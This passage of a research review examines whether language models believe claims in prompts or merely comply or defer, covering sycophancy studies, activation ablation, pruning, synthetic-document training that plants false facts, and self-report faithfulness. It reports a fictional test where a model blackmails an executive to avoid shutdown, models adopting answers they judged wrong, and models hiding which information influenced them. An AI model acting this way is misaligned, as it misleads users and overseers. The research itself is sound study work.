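Guo et al. and Zheng et al. used benchmarks that measure obedience, safety and general ability, not how readily a model accepts factual claims. Li et al. did measure acceptance of claims, but didn't isolate the effect of hierarchy training. A decisive experiment would compare how readily a model accepts claims with and without that training.

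An experiment could test whether training a model to obey a source also makes the model more likely to believe that source. It would use several copies of one model. The first copy would train on conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, with rewards for following the system prompt. The second would train for just as long on the same tasks without conflicts, to control for the effects of extra practice. Zheng's dataset already contains both kinds of example. A third copy could train on the conflicts with rewards for following the user instead. If obedience training does affect belief, the first copy should become more inclined to believe system prompts and the third more inclined to believe users.

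The researcher would then give every copy the same factual claims in each channel, with the same wording and position. Half the claims should be true, because a model that rejects everything will look discerning if all the claims are false. The researcher should also check that the first copy had learned the hierarchy. The results for tool output would distinguish three possible lessons.

| What the first copy learned | Orders in tool output | True claims in tool output | False claims in tool output |
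|---|---|---|---|
| Whose orders prevail, and nothing about facts | Obeys fewer | Uptake unchanged | Uptake unchanged |
| To discount all text from low-ranking channels | Obeys fewer | Uptake falls | Uptake falls |
| To check low-ranking text more carefully | Obeys fewer | Little change | Uptake falls where the model can check |

Zheng's main training examples contain conflicts only between system prompts and users, so a model might not apply what it learned to tools. IH-Challenge uses the full ranking, and Guo and colleagues have released the dataset. Their original and trained versions of GPT-5-Mini are close to the pair of models the experiment needs. But the trained version was also trained on writing and tool use, while the original had no further training, so this extra training could explain a difference in uptake between them.

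## Evidence from inside the model

Comparing a model before and after training can show whether obedience and belief change together. Researchers can also change a single model's internal calculations and observe the effect on its answers. This could show whether the freight agent processes a customer's report of a cancelled ferry the same way as the harbour master's, even if it books a lorry after both.

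### Activations, directions and weights

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or part of a word. The activations depend on the prompt, while the model's weights are the same in every conversation.

Suppose a researcher runs hundreds of questions with a note from the harbour master and again without it, averages the activations in each case, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a *direction*, the pattern by which the note typically shifts the activations. To remove a direction, the researcher subtracts however much of that pattern a list of activations contains. If h is the list and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new list is

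h′ = h − (h · v)v.

Here h · v is the sum you get by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding the results. For example, with only two activations, h = (5, 10) and v = (0.6, 0.8), h · v is 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11. The new list, h − (h · v)v, is then (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along v.

*Pruning* sets some of the weights to zero, so it affects every prompt. Both methods test whether a part of the model influences its answers. A *probe*, by contrast, is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it.

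### Separate signals for sources and users

Kumar and Chopra gave models their trivia questions with the same wrong answer attributed to either a "verified source" or a user claiming to be an expert. They fitted one direction in the models' activations to each kind of prompt, then removed each direction on both kinds while the models answered. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the models gave the wrong answer.

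| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from the source | Wrong answer from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| OLMo-2 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
| OLMo-2 | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source or user direction mainly reduced uptake from the matching speaker. GPT-OSS followed the user slightly more often without the source direction, so the removal didn't just make the model more accurate. The separation is only partial in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced uptake from the user at least as much as removing the user direction did.

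The method failed in OLMo-2. Removing the user direction had no effect on uptake from the user. As a control, Kumar and Chopra also removed a third direction, which separates the model's normal assistant manner from its manner when playing other characters. This reduced uptake from the source by 70.1 points, about as much as removing the source direction did. In the other three models, the control changed uptake by less than 3 points. Kumar and Chopra therefore exclude OLMo-2 from their conclusion that the two signals are separate.

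The source and user directions are similar even though the two signals have very different effects. The angle between them is about 24 degrees in Qwen3.5 and 6 degrees in GPT-OSS, so removing one also removes most of the other. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction encodes that somebody has endorsed an answer, while a small remainder specific to the speaker affects whether the model follows it, though they have not isolated that remainder.

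The two kinds of prompt also differed in position, with the source's note before the question and the user's claim after it. Ni's experiments showed how much position alone can matter, so Kumar and Chopra ran a stricter test. The prompt described the speaker as "a verified expert source" or "the user" and then quoted the same sentence. They calculated the average difference between the activations for the two speakers, removed the part that both endorsements shared, and added or subtracted the rest while the model read the note.

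With no change to the activations, Qwen3.5 favoured the wrong answer 20.1 points more often when it came from the source than when it came from the user. Shifting the activations towards the user's pattern made the model favour the source's wrong answer 11.0 points less often, and shifting them towards the source's pattern made it favour the user's wrong answer 11.8 points more often. The shift towards the user's pattern removed 55 to 61 percent of the gap in the three models tested, and it worked about as well when the note came before the question.

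This is good evidence that the models' response depends on an internal signal about the speaker. But "a verified expert source" also sounds more reliable than "the user", so the signal may represent the speaker's reliability rather than identity. An ideal Bayesian would also need a signal of reliability. The test also didn't include an equally expert third party, which it would need to isolate deference.

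The source direction also had an effect in other channels. Removing it cut Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers from 26.8 to about 3 percent when the false endorsement was in a system message, and from 41 to about 10 percent when it was in a retrieved document. Removing the user direction changed each rate by less than 5 percentage points. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction left most of the uptake in both channels, so other signals must contribute in that model.

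In a related experiment, Kumar and Chopra fitted one direction to true and false endorsements together. Removing it cut Qwen3.5's uptake of false claims from 42.7 to 5.2 percent. The model again gave green as the third colour of the Hungarian flag, so the note had not erased that fact. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the model could still learn from a source that was right. Removing the direction might prevent this, because it was fitted partly to true endorsements.

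### Weights that support both kinds of uptake

Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights behind sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then tested whether the same weights helped the models learn from reliable sources. They collected 512 cases per model in which a user's false suggestion or expression of doubt had made the model abandon a correct answer. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the *loss*, a number that is higher when the model finds a given reply less likely:

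predicted change in loss = −w × (change in loss per unit increase in w).

For example, if w is 0.2 and the loss falls at a rate of 3 per unit increase in w, removing the weight should raise the loss by 0.6 and make the sycophantic reply less likely. Shapira and colleagues protected the weights that mattered most for answering neutral questions and following ordinary instructions. They removed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights from the rest, about one in ten million.

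The pruned models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and with new kinds of pressure. They did nearly as well as before on tests of reading, factual knowledge and programming. They could also still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they were still using the prompt. But they responded less to claims from experts, reference works and tools, whether those sources were right or wrong. The researchers had not used any claims from such sources when they chose which weights to prune.

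They then repeated the selection using only cases in which a reliable source had changed the model's answer. About a third of the 1,000 selected weights were the same as before. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, 70 to 85 percent of the weights were the same, so the overlap between the two behaviours was roughly 40 to 50 percent of what the method would be expected to find if both behaviours relied on the same weights. A selection based on recalling facts shared far fewer weights with the original set, so the overlap probably doesn't come only from weights that any factual answer needs.

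The pruning experiment leaves open whether sycophancy and useful updating can be separated. The procedure protected neutral answers but not answers based on a reliable source, so it could remove weights that served both purposes. Protecting those answers too might yield weights that affect only the user's influence. This seems worth trying because most of the weights selected for sycophancy were not also selected for reliable sources.

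### How signals can be separate when weights are shared

A model can distinguish its sources and still use some of the same machinery to turn their claims into answers. Suppose one clerk updates a freight company's timetable using reports from customers and the harbour master, each stamped with its sender. The directions resemble the stamps, and the shared weights resemble the clerk. If somebody removes the harbour master's stamps, the clerk may stop acting on those reports but still act on the customers', whereas if the clerk leaves, nobody acts on either.

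Kumar and Chopra also found signs that endorsements from sources and pressure from users act through some of the same machinery inside the model. They took the direction fitted to source endorsements and added it to the models' activations during conversations in which users kept insisting on a false claim. Among conversations where the model first resisted, the share in which it then gave in rose from 39 to 91 percent for GPT-OSS and from 45 to 63 percent for Qwen3.5. Some of the effect may be damage to the model rather than persuasion, since GPT-OSS fell into repetitive loops in one published example. The increases in the OLMo models and Gemma-4 were small enough to be due to chance.

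The two studies used different models and claims, which may also explain why their results differ. Together, they make it unlikely that a wholly separate mechanism for pleasing users explains sycophancy. But they don't show that the models believe what users tell them. The shared weights may help copy a named answer into the reply, which a model would have to do whether it was updating, deferring, complying or answering on the prompt's terms.

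### From a stated opinion to an answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined how a user's opinion changes the answers of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who planted false statements in models' reasoning.) The study used questions that each model answered correctly until the user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

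To find where the opinion took effect, the researchers ran the model with and without it, then replaced activations from the first run with those from the second, one layer at a time. If a replacement restored the correct answer, the opinion had influenced the answer through the activations at that layer. For comparison, they swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion. This changed the correct letter, so it showed where the model selected an answer.

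In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the opinion began at around layer 12 to affect the place where the model writes its answer. The model started selecting an answer only at layer 17. A small number of *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier words in the text, carried the opinion. Disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, more heads carried the opinion.

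These heads did more than copy a letter, since eight of the ten most influential ones were the same when the user only described the answer, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Kawada and Kellis similarly found that the effect of a wrong number in an arithmetic prompt depended on how the prompt presented it. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the number 86 percent of the time when the prompt presented it as the answer, but 33 percent of the time when the prompt presented it as the answer to an unrelated problem.

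Wang and colleagues had earlier found that the same Llama model's preference turned towards the user's answer at around layer 19, and they described this as the opinion overriding what the model had learned. But in their measurements, the model never strongly preferred the correct answer when the user had stated an opinion. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the opinion arrives first and biases the search for an answer, so the model may have no finished correct answer to override.

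This fits poorly with the idea that the model first computes the true answer and then outputs a different one. It doesn't rule out that idea, because both studies tracked the model's preference by converting its activations at each layer into the answer it would give, and that method can miss an answer stored in another form.

Doubt without a suggested answer seems to work differently. When the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential heads were the same as when the user suggested an answer. Several of the others contained information about the original correct answer and appeared to suppress it. But the model had stated that answer earlier in the conversation, so the information may have come from the text rather than from the model's stored knowledge.

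Chen and colleagues attributed the opinions only to the user, so we don't know whether their "opinion heads" respond to users in particular or to any proposed answer. Attributing the same answer to a textbook and then to a stranger would help settle this, and would connect their work to the source and user directions.

### A character's belief and the facts

A model can also represent a claim as somebody's opinion without accepting it. If a prompt says that Anna believes a cup is blue but it is actually red, capable models answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) investigates how models keep these answers separate.

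Steele and colleagues searched for a small part of the activations that would change the model's answer when copied from one prompt to another. For example, copying it from a prompt in which Anna believes the cup is red should change the answer about her belief from blue to red. The part they found also controlled the answer about the cup's real colour. Across three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, its effect on that answer was 87 to 95 percent as strong as its effect on the answer about Anna's belief. They call it a *value slot* because it holds a colour without determining whether that colour is Anna's belief or the fact.

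Another part of the activations, at the end of the question, determines which colour the model reports. Steele and colleagues call this a *router*. One router selects the believed colour, and a separate one selects the real colour. The researchers copied a belief router from a prompt about a different object in a different colour into a question that the model would have answered with the cup's real colour. The model then reported the colour Anna believed the cup to be. It never reported the colour from the other prompt, so the router had changed which colour the model selected without bringing in a new one.

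Removing the routers confirmed that the models use them. OLMo-2 normally correctly answered 96 percent of the questions about beliefs and all of those about reality. Without the matching router, these rates fell to 0 and 2 percent, respectively. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

Finding "cancelled" in the value slot would not show that the freight agent believes the ferry is cancelled, because the agent may have stored the word as the customer's opinion. To tell what the agent believes, we would need to check which value it uses when it decides how to send the freight.

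The experiment is limited as a test of belief because both colours come from the prompt and the model knows nothing else about the cup. "Reality" here means what the text presents as real, so a model that accepted the prompt's statements only for the purpose of answering could produce all of these results. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the activations amount to a belief. They used a small set of sentence patterns, mostly about colours. In a harder test, Anna would deny something the model knows from training, and no sentence in the prompt would state the truth.

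### Adopting answers that fail a check

The most direct challenge to inferring belief from uptake comes from logic problems. Kawada and Kellis asked models to mark each statement in a set true or false so that the answers met a list of conditions. One condition might be that the ferry is running, the coast road is open or the customer can wait. Checking a proposed solution only requires going through the list, but finding one can take a long search.

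Twelve models received proposed solutions that each broke at least one condition, and they gave these as their own answers 93 to 100 percent of the time. In separate conversations, where they could write out their working, the same models judged whether the proposals were valid. Eleven models rejected at least 90 percent of them, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73 percent. Each model still adopted 93 to 100 percent of the proposals it rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the proposals even though it judged them all invalid.

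The high rejection rates don't by themselves prove that the models could check the proposals, because every proposal in this test was invalid and a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100 percent. When valid solutions were included and the models had to judge a whole solution in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. The models did better on single conditions. Eleven had an accuracy between 67 and 100 percent, averaged over satisfied and violated conditions, and Llama-3.1-8B had 53 percent. Most of the models therefore had some ability to find the fault.

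The pattern recurred in physics and molecular biology problems. In the 18 combinations of model and task where Kawada and Kellis had informative checks, the models adopted between 42 and 99 percent of the wrong answers they had rejected, and more than 80 percent in 13 of the combinations. Rejecting an answer usually made almost no difference to whether a model adopted it. The main exception was writing the complementary strand of a DNA sequence, where checking is especially easy.

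These results weaken the inference from uptake to belief because the same model can endorse a claim in one task and reject it in another. Suppose the freight agent books a lorry after reading a report that the ferry is cancelled, but rejects the report when asked to compare it with the port's live departures. The booking shows that the report influenced the agent, but it would be misleading to say without qualification that the agent believes the ferry is cancelled.

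The models also may not have known an answer was false while they were giving it, because the check was in another conversation and a model may never carry it out when it only has to answer. In the science problems, the models could use up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) to work through a problem before answering, but ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B used more, and it adopted wrong answers 45 percent of the time when its working was shortest and 21 percent when it was longest. This suggests that thinking for longer helps a model use its ability to check, although the length of the working may also depend on the problem.

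Some models may also have adopted invalid solutions without believing them, because they couldn't solve the problems themselves. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6 percent of the logic problems without help. It adopted invalid solutions 99.8 percent of the time when they came from a tool and 99.0 percent when they came from a user. An experiment that let the models decline to answer without penalty would show how often this happens.

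### Readable signals that don't control the answer

A model can contain the information needed to reject a claim and not use it. Kawada and Kellis showed this with the last digits of arithmetic answers, which a model can check without doing the whole calculation. A probe that distinguished wrong answers with the correct last digit from other wrong answers scored 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with about 0.47 for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

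The researchers then shifted the activations along the direction that separated the two kinds of answer. As they increased the shift, Gemma's rate of accepting the shown value rose from 37 to 53 percent, while shifting along a random direction changed it by only 1.5 points. Llama's answers hardly changed, even when the researchers tried the shift at other layers, although the signal was at least as easy to read in Llama as in Gemma.

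This is possible because a probe is separate from the model it reads. A visitor to the freight office could read the temperature from a thermometer on the wall even if nobody there checked it when booking a ferry. Similarly, a probe can find information in an earlier layer whether or not later layers use it, so the probe's result doesn't show whether they do.

Two of the other studies contain similar cases. Kumar and Chopra found a direction in Gemma-4-26B that tracked how authoritative a note sounded. The notes strongly influenced the model, but removing this direction at the setting they report only reduced uptake of false claims from 58.7 to 55.8 percent. Steele and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, but the value slot at that word did not select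 between the two.

If removing one direction has no effect, the model may still use the information that direction represents, either in another form or in several places at once. Gemma-4-26B must have some way of responding to authoritative notes, even though this method did not identify it.

A model's answer can also depend on something other than what it says about a claim. In another experiment, Kawada and Kellis gave 60 arithmetic problems, each with a wrong value, to Llama-3.1-8B. When they asked for a verdict before the answer, the model called the value correct in 58 cases but gave it as the answer in only 28. They then replaced some of the model's activations with activations from runs in which it had not adopted the value. With this change, the model rejected the value in all 60 answers and, when asked for a verdict afterwards, called it incorrect every time.

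The later verdict had changed to match the altered answer. Similarly, if a tester asks the freight agent after the booking whether the ferry is cancelled, the agent may say "yes" because it booked the lorry, in which case the answer isn't evidence of the belief that led to the booking.

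## Tests of whether the new answer behaves like a belief

If the freight agent has just booked a lorry and says the ferry is cancelled only for that reason, one follow-up question won't reveal what it believed beforehand. Some recent experiments therefore go beyond the first answer and test what else the model does with a claim, whether it gives the claim up when challenged, how it revises its answer given new evidence, and whether it can report which information it used.

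### Facts installed by training

Comparison with a clearer case, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, helps in judging whether a claim in a prompt produces belief. In this method, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true. Researchers then train a second model to predict those documents, which changes its weights. Later prompts don't mention the claim, so if the second model repeats it, the model can't be obeying the prompt or answering as if the prompt's claims were true.

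*Believe It or Not* (2025) measures *belief depth*, or how deeply a model holds such a fact, by testing whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents things it really knows. According to the summary in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), only training on synthetic documents did well on all three tests, while placing the fact in a prompt did not.

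*Believe It or Not* found that the people and institutions making a claim in the training documents had little effect on how strongly the model came to believe it. It mattered more that the documents agreed with each other and stated the false fact directly. In the experiments with prompts, by contrast, changing the named source often changed the answer. The training result may not hold for every kind of training, since technical language in the documents did strengthen belief somewhat, and earlier research had suggested that models learn to trust reliable-looking training documents more.

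### Facts placed in a tagged system prompt

Training a new model for every false fact is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its system prompt. They measured success by the *belief rate*, the share of replies that act on the fact without citing the tag or the system prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. Another language model judged the replies.

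Their main tests used three kinds of question. Some gave the model a task that depended on the fact, such as writing a travel guide to Canada's capital after the tag had changed the capital to New York City. Others asked about consequences of the fact, and the rest asked for a rough estimate that took several steps of reasoning from it.

Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B had a belief rate near zero on all three. When it went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, and Sutradhar and Roger count such a reply as a failure, so the low rate doesn't show that the model ignored the tag. They chose this strict rule because they wanted the model to treat the fact like something it had learned in its original training, which it would normally state without giving a source. In a separate check with 80 facts, the model went along with the fact in 30 percent of its replies,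 but only 8 percent of all replies did so without citing the prompt.

They then trained the model on synthetic documents about many claims. Each training example began with a claim in the tag, followed by a document written as if the claim were true, so the model learned to continue the text as though whatever was in the tag were true. For example, one tag stated that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared, and the document after it expressed grief at the loss. Some of the tagged claims were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The training also included ordinary requests with an empty tag, an irrelevant claim in the tag, or no tag.

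On simple questions about facts not used in training, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 10 percentage points. The same program wrote the training and test facts, which probably raised these rates. On facts from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 facts to 0.6 after 4,000.

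The trained model fell short on every test with events after its original training data ended, such as today's ferry cancellation, because it knew nothing about them and attributed the claim to its prompt. Results were also weaker for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After the same training, it acted on the tagged fact about 90 percent of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 percent of replies.

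Tests on related tasks show whether a new answer carries over, but a model can also work out the consequences of a claim it treats only as a premise of the exercise. In one published example, a user asks how many years separated the founding of Facebook and the creation of Python "based on this account". In its reasoning, the model dates Python to 2015 "as per the given account". The judge counted this as belief, although the model seems to be answering only on the assumption that the account is true.

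### Holding the fact under challenge

Sutradhar and Roger also had a user challenge the model twice, first by asking whether it was sure and then by saying that authoritative references stated the opposite. In a comparison with 80 facts, the original model kept asserting the false fact through both challenges in 0.6 percent of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47 percent. Models each trained on documents about a single fact did so more often. They also stayed consistent with the false fact more often when a question assumed the true version, which meant contradicting the user.

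A challenge measures how firmly the model keeps its answer, for whatever reason. A model that believed the fact might still give way, because the user is offering new evidence. If the freight agent is 95 percent sure of the cancellation and expects users who have checked to be right 95 percent of the time, the challenge should leave it undecided. The agent might also give way out of deference. Keeping the answer doesn't prove belief, because an agent that treats the system prompt as a rule has no reason to drop the rule when a user objects.

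The researchers also examined the model's internal activations using a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make the model more likely to say. They applied the lens just after the model had read the fact and counted how many of the ten strongest words meant something like "false" or "mistaken".

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words, on average |
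|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

The model trained on tagged facts thus showed no more sign of doubt about false ones than about true ones. This is evidence against the idea that it internally marks the fact as false but answers as if it were true. It's weaker evidence for belief, since the training may have taught the model not to check what is in the tag. People reading a novel don't keep thinking "false" either, though they don't believe the story. In support of this concern, the training also reduced the signs of doubt about false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 words to about 0.3, so some of the effect is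 a general drop in doubt.

### Training against the measure

Many of the trained model's replies still mentioned the prompt, so Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded replies for acting on the fact without naming the tag or the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, to the level of single-fact training on some tests.

But the reward was almost the same as the belief rate. A model could earn it by coming to treat the fact as its own knowledge or by learning not to mention the prompt, and the researchers warn that the second possibility makes their measure harder to trust. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, the model stopped writing nearly all of its reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0, which is weak evidence that its beliefs were the deepest.

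The Jacobian lens is a partial check because the reward did not depend on it. After reinforcement learning, the model gave up facts more often under challenge if those facts had produced more falsity words in the lens's output, with a correlation of −0.37. This relation was absent before reinforcement learning, so the lens may miss whatever made the earlier model give up facts.

It is harder still to test whether a model believes claims about its own situation. The researchers gave a trained version of Qwen3.6-27B a fictional job in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and varied where the prompt said that the deployment was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with this statement in the tag, 13 with it elsewhere in the system prompt, 20 with it in the user message, and 13 without it. None of the placements had a clear effect. Even without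 the statement, the model seldom said that it was in a test, so there was little suspicion to remove. The researchers make no claim about belief here, because behaviour alone can't show whether the model believed the statement or only went along with it.

### Revision when new evidence arrives

A model can hold two equal estimates with different firmness, which is what the coin-toss experiments by Li and colleagues measured. (These are not the Li and colleagues who compared users with documents.) The researchers gave nine open-weight models information about a coin in four forms:

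- a *record* listing every toss;
- a *summary* giving the number of heads and tails;
- a *told rate*, in which a source reports the probability of heads;
- an *instruction* to assume a certain probability.

They then added new tosses and measured how far the model's estimate moved. Let π be the proportion of heads in the original information and κ the proportion in m new tosses. The new estimate is approximately

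c + aπ + Sκ,

where c is a constant, a measures how much the original information still counts, and S measures how much the new tosses count. The *weight* of the original estimate is

w = m × a/S.

The weight is measured in tosses. For an ideal Bayesian who starts with no preference and sees 64 tosses, then 16 more, a = 64/82 and S = 16/82. The weight is then 16 × 64/16 = 64, the number of tosses used for the original estimate.

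A record and a summary of the same tosses contain the same evidence about the coin, so they should have the same weight. To test this, the researchers chose cases where a record and a summary of 64 tosses had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. When Qwen3-8B had started from the record, its final estimate was 12 percentage points higher if 75 percent of the new tosses were heads than if 25 percent were. When it had started from the summary, the difference was 26 points. For an ideal Bayesian, it would be about 10 points in both cases. Three of the other five models also changed their estimates more after starting from the summary, one changed its estimate more after starting from the record, and only Qwen3-32B treated the two alike.

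Rewording the question changed the weights even more. One version was about the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and the other was about the probability that the next toss would be heads. An ideal Bayesian would answer both from the same belief. The table gives the weights in tosses, and "fixed" means that new tosses produced no measurable revision or that the weight exceeded 1,000.

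| Model | Told rate, next hundred | Told rate, next toss | Instruction, next hundred | Instruction, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | fixed | 54 | fixed | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 288 | 10 | fixed | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 205 | 23 | fixed | fixed |
| Qwen3-32B | 77 | 5.5 | fixed | fixed |
| Gemma-3-27B | 95 | 6 | fixed | 433 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 4.2 | fixed | 163 |

With the first question, most models revised what a source had told them but kept to what they had been instructed to assume, as expected if they update on sources and comply with instructions. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception and treated both as fixed. With the second question, it revised both by about the same amount. How firmly Llama seems to hold the rate a source gave it therefore depends on which question a tester asks, and neither question separates its response to a source from its compliance with an instruction.

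New evidence can also reveal an effect of the source's reliability that doesn't show in the model's first answer. Some prompts stated that the source had been accurate 95 percent of the time, and others said 55 percent. When asked about the next hundred tosses, Qwen3-8B at first gave the less reliable source at least as much weight as the more reliable one. After 16 new tosses, the rate stated by the more reliable source kept 77 percent of its original influence on the estimate, while the rate stated by the less reliable source kept only 30 percent. When asked about the next toss, the model gave the less reliable source less weight from the start.

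Li and colleagues suggest that each answer depends on what the model retrieves from the prompt for that question, rather than on a stored count of the evidence. When they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from the later stages of Llama's processing, the estimate depended about two-thirds less on the record, and its weight fell by about as much. When three larger models reasoned before answering and wrote out the counts, a record and a summary of 64 tosses both had weights between 58 and 67. Testers should therefore compare speakers both with and without reasoning, because a model that revises badly when it answers immediately may revise well when it can count first.

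The method works best for distinguishing updating from compliance. It's less useful for ruling out conditional answering, since a model can revise its answer as a story develops without taking the story to be true. It also isolates deference only if the new evidence comes from somebody other than the user. In the ferry example, the tester could give the agent a cancellation report from the harbour master, the customer or the manager, then add the same live departures in each case.

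### One belief behind many answers

A belief should also explain more than one answer at the same moment. Of the 16 questions that Smolin and Wilder asked about each case, one asked for a numerical probability, two for rougher judgments of likelihood, and 13 for decisions. The decisions included bets at various odds, instructions to act above a stated probability, and choices in which one kind of mistake cost more than the other. They used the degree of belief z that they inferred from the three probability questions to predict the 13 decisions, and also did the reverse. For each decision, the prediction took the form

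log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z),

where α sets how cautious the model is in that decision and β sets how sharply it responds to its belief.

Inferring two numbers per case instead of one barely improved the predictions. For the strongest models, the probability the model stated worked almost as well as the number inferred from all its other answers. Weaker models were less consistent and often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was presented as a bet. Their answers could still reflect one belief, but a tester couldn't infer it from a single decision.

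The researchers did not vary who supplied the information, but their method could be adapted for that. The tester would first fit α and β using cases with no claim about the ferry, then repeat all the questions after a claim from the harbour master, a passer-by, the user or the manager. The prediction would gain a term for the speaker:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z) + γ.

If the speaker matters only as evidence, all of the speaker's effect should go through z, and γ should be zero for every decision. Suppose the agent gives the ferry an 8 percent chance of sailing after the harbour master's report and a 25 percent chance after the passer-by's. It can take any of four bets, which win 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the ferry sails and lose 1 point if it doesn't. The bets are worth taking when the chance of sailing is above 5, 10, 20 and 33 percent respectively, so the agent should take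 only the first bet after the harbour master's report and the first three after the passer-by's.

Suppose the manager's note says the ferry is cancelled. The agent books a lorry but still gives the ferry a 90 percent chance of sailing and accepts all four bets. No single z fits both the booking and the bets, so the booking would need a large γ. Compliance predicts this pattern when the agent takes the note as a rule about freight.

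The tester should put the same reasoning before each of the 16 questions. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, answers generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. The test could still miss a model that answered consistently on the terms of a story, because its 16 answers could fit one number perfectly. It could also miss a model that deferred to the user in all 16, unless the model gave some of the answers to someone else or the tester compared the user with an equally informed third party.

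### Whether models report what they used

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can report what influenced their answers, which would be a simpler way to find out. They asked trivia questions with an added piece of information, such as a user's suggested answer, and told the model to finish with a line naming any information its answer depended on. They also asked each question four times without the added information. They called the information *influential* if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in the four attempts without it. They called it not influential if the model gave that answer in at least three of the four attempts without it, or didn't adopt the answer when the information was present.

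Nine of eleven leading commercial models named the user's suggestion in their final line in only 1 to 31 percent of the cases where it influenced their answer. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 10 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17 percent. The other two models named it more often, but they also named it when it had made no difference. The researchers also gave eight of the models two kinds of system-prompt note. One presented an answer key "for grading only" and the other stated the answer as neutral context. Each cell in the table shows how often a model named the information when it influenced the answer, then how often it did so when the information had no influence.

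| Model | User's suggestion | Answer key in system prompt | Neutral note in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 81% / 41% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% / 65% | 0% / 1% | 56% / 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% / 3% | 50% / 1% | 98% / 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% / 1% | 92% / 0% | 100% / 96% |

Some of the figures for the answer key come from very few cases, only 8 for GPT-5. But the overall pattern is clear enough to show that the channel and the wording affect what a model reports using. Gemini reliably reported using the answer key but hardly ever reported using the user's suggestion. GPT-5 did not report using the key, possibly because it read "for grading only" as a request for confidentiality and complied.

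Zhou and colleagues then trained several smaller models to report correctly which information had influenced their answers. They kept each model's own reasoning and answer and replaced only the final line, using the test above to determine the correct report. For user suggestions, this raised Qwen3-8B's *balanced accuracy* from 0.49 to 0.86. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model names influential information and how often it leaves out the rest, so random guessing scores 0.5.

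The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from other AI systems, but no system-prompt notes. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B still failed to name 72 percent of influential system-prompt notes, compared with 17 percent of influential user suggestions. Adding "in the system prompt" to the instruction's list of places helped only slightly. The model seems to have learned to report certain kinds of information rather than to recognize in general what had influenced it.

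Where the model reports its sources also matters. Another version of the training taught Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the user's influence in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, which is all the user would see. This may help explain why the original Qwen3-8B seemed so open about its prompt in Sutradhar and Roger's tests, since a mention anywhere in the reasoning counted.

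Even an accurate report of whether the model relied on the claim can't show which of the four readings is correct. "I relied on your suggestion" is equally true of an agent that treated the user as a good witness and one that wanted to agree. A report of no reliance is also ambiguous, because a claim can reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway. Comparing answers with and without the claim is still the better test of influence. The model's report may help explain how the influence worked, but only if it accurately describes the model's reasons as well as naming the source.

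### Citing a source and believing it

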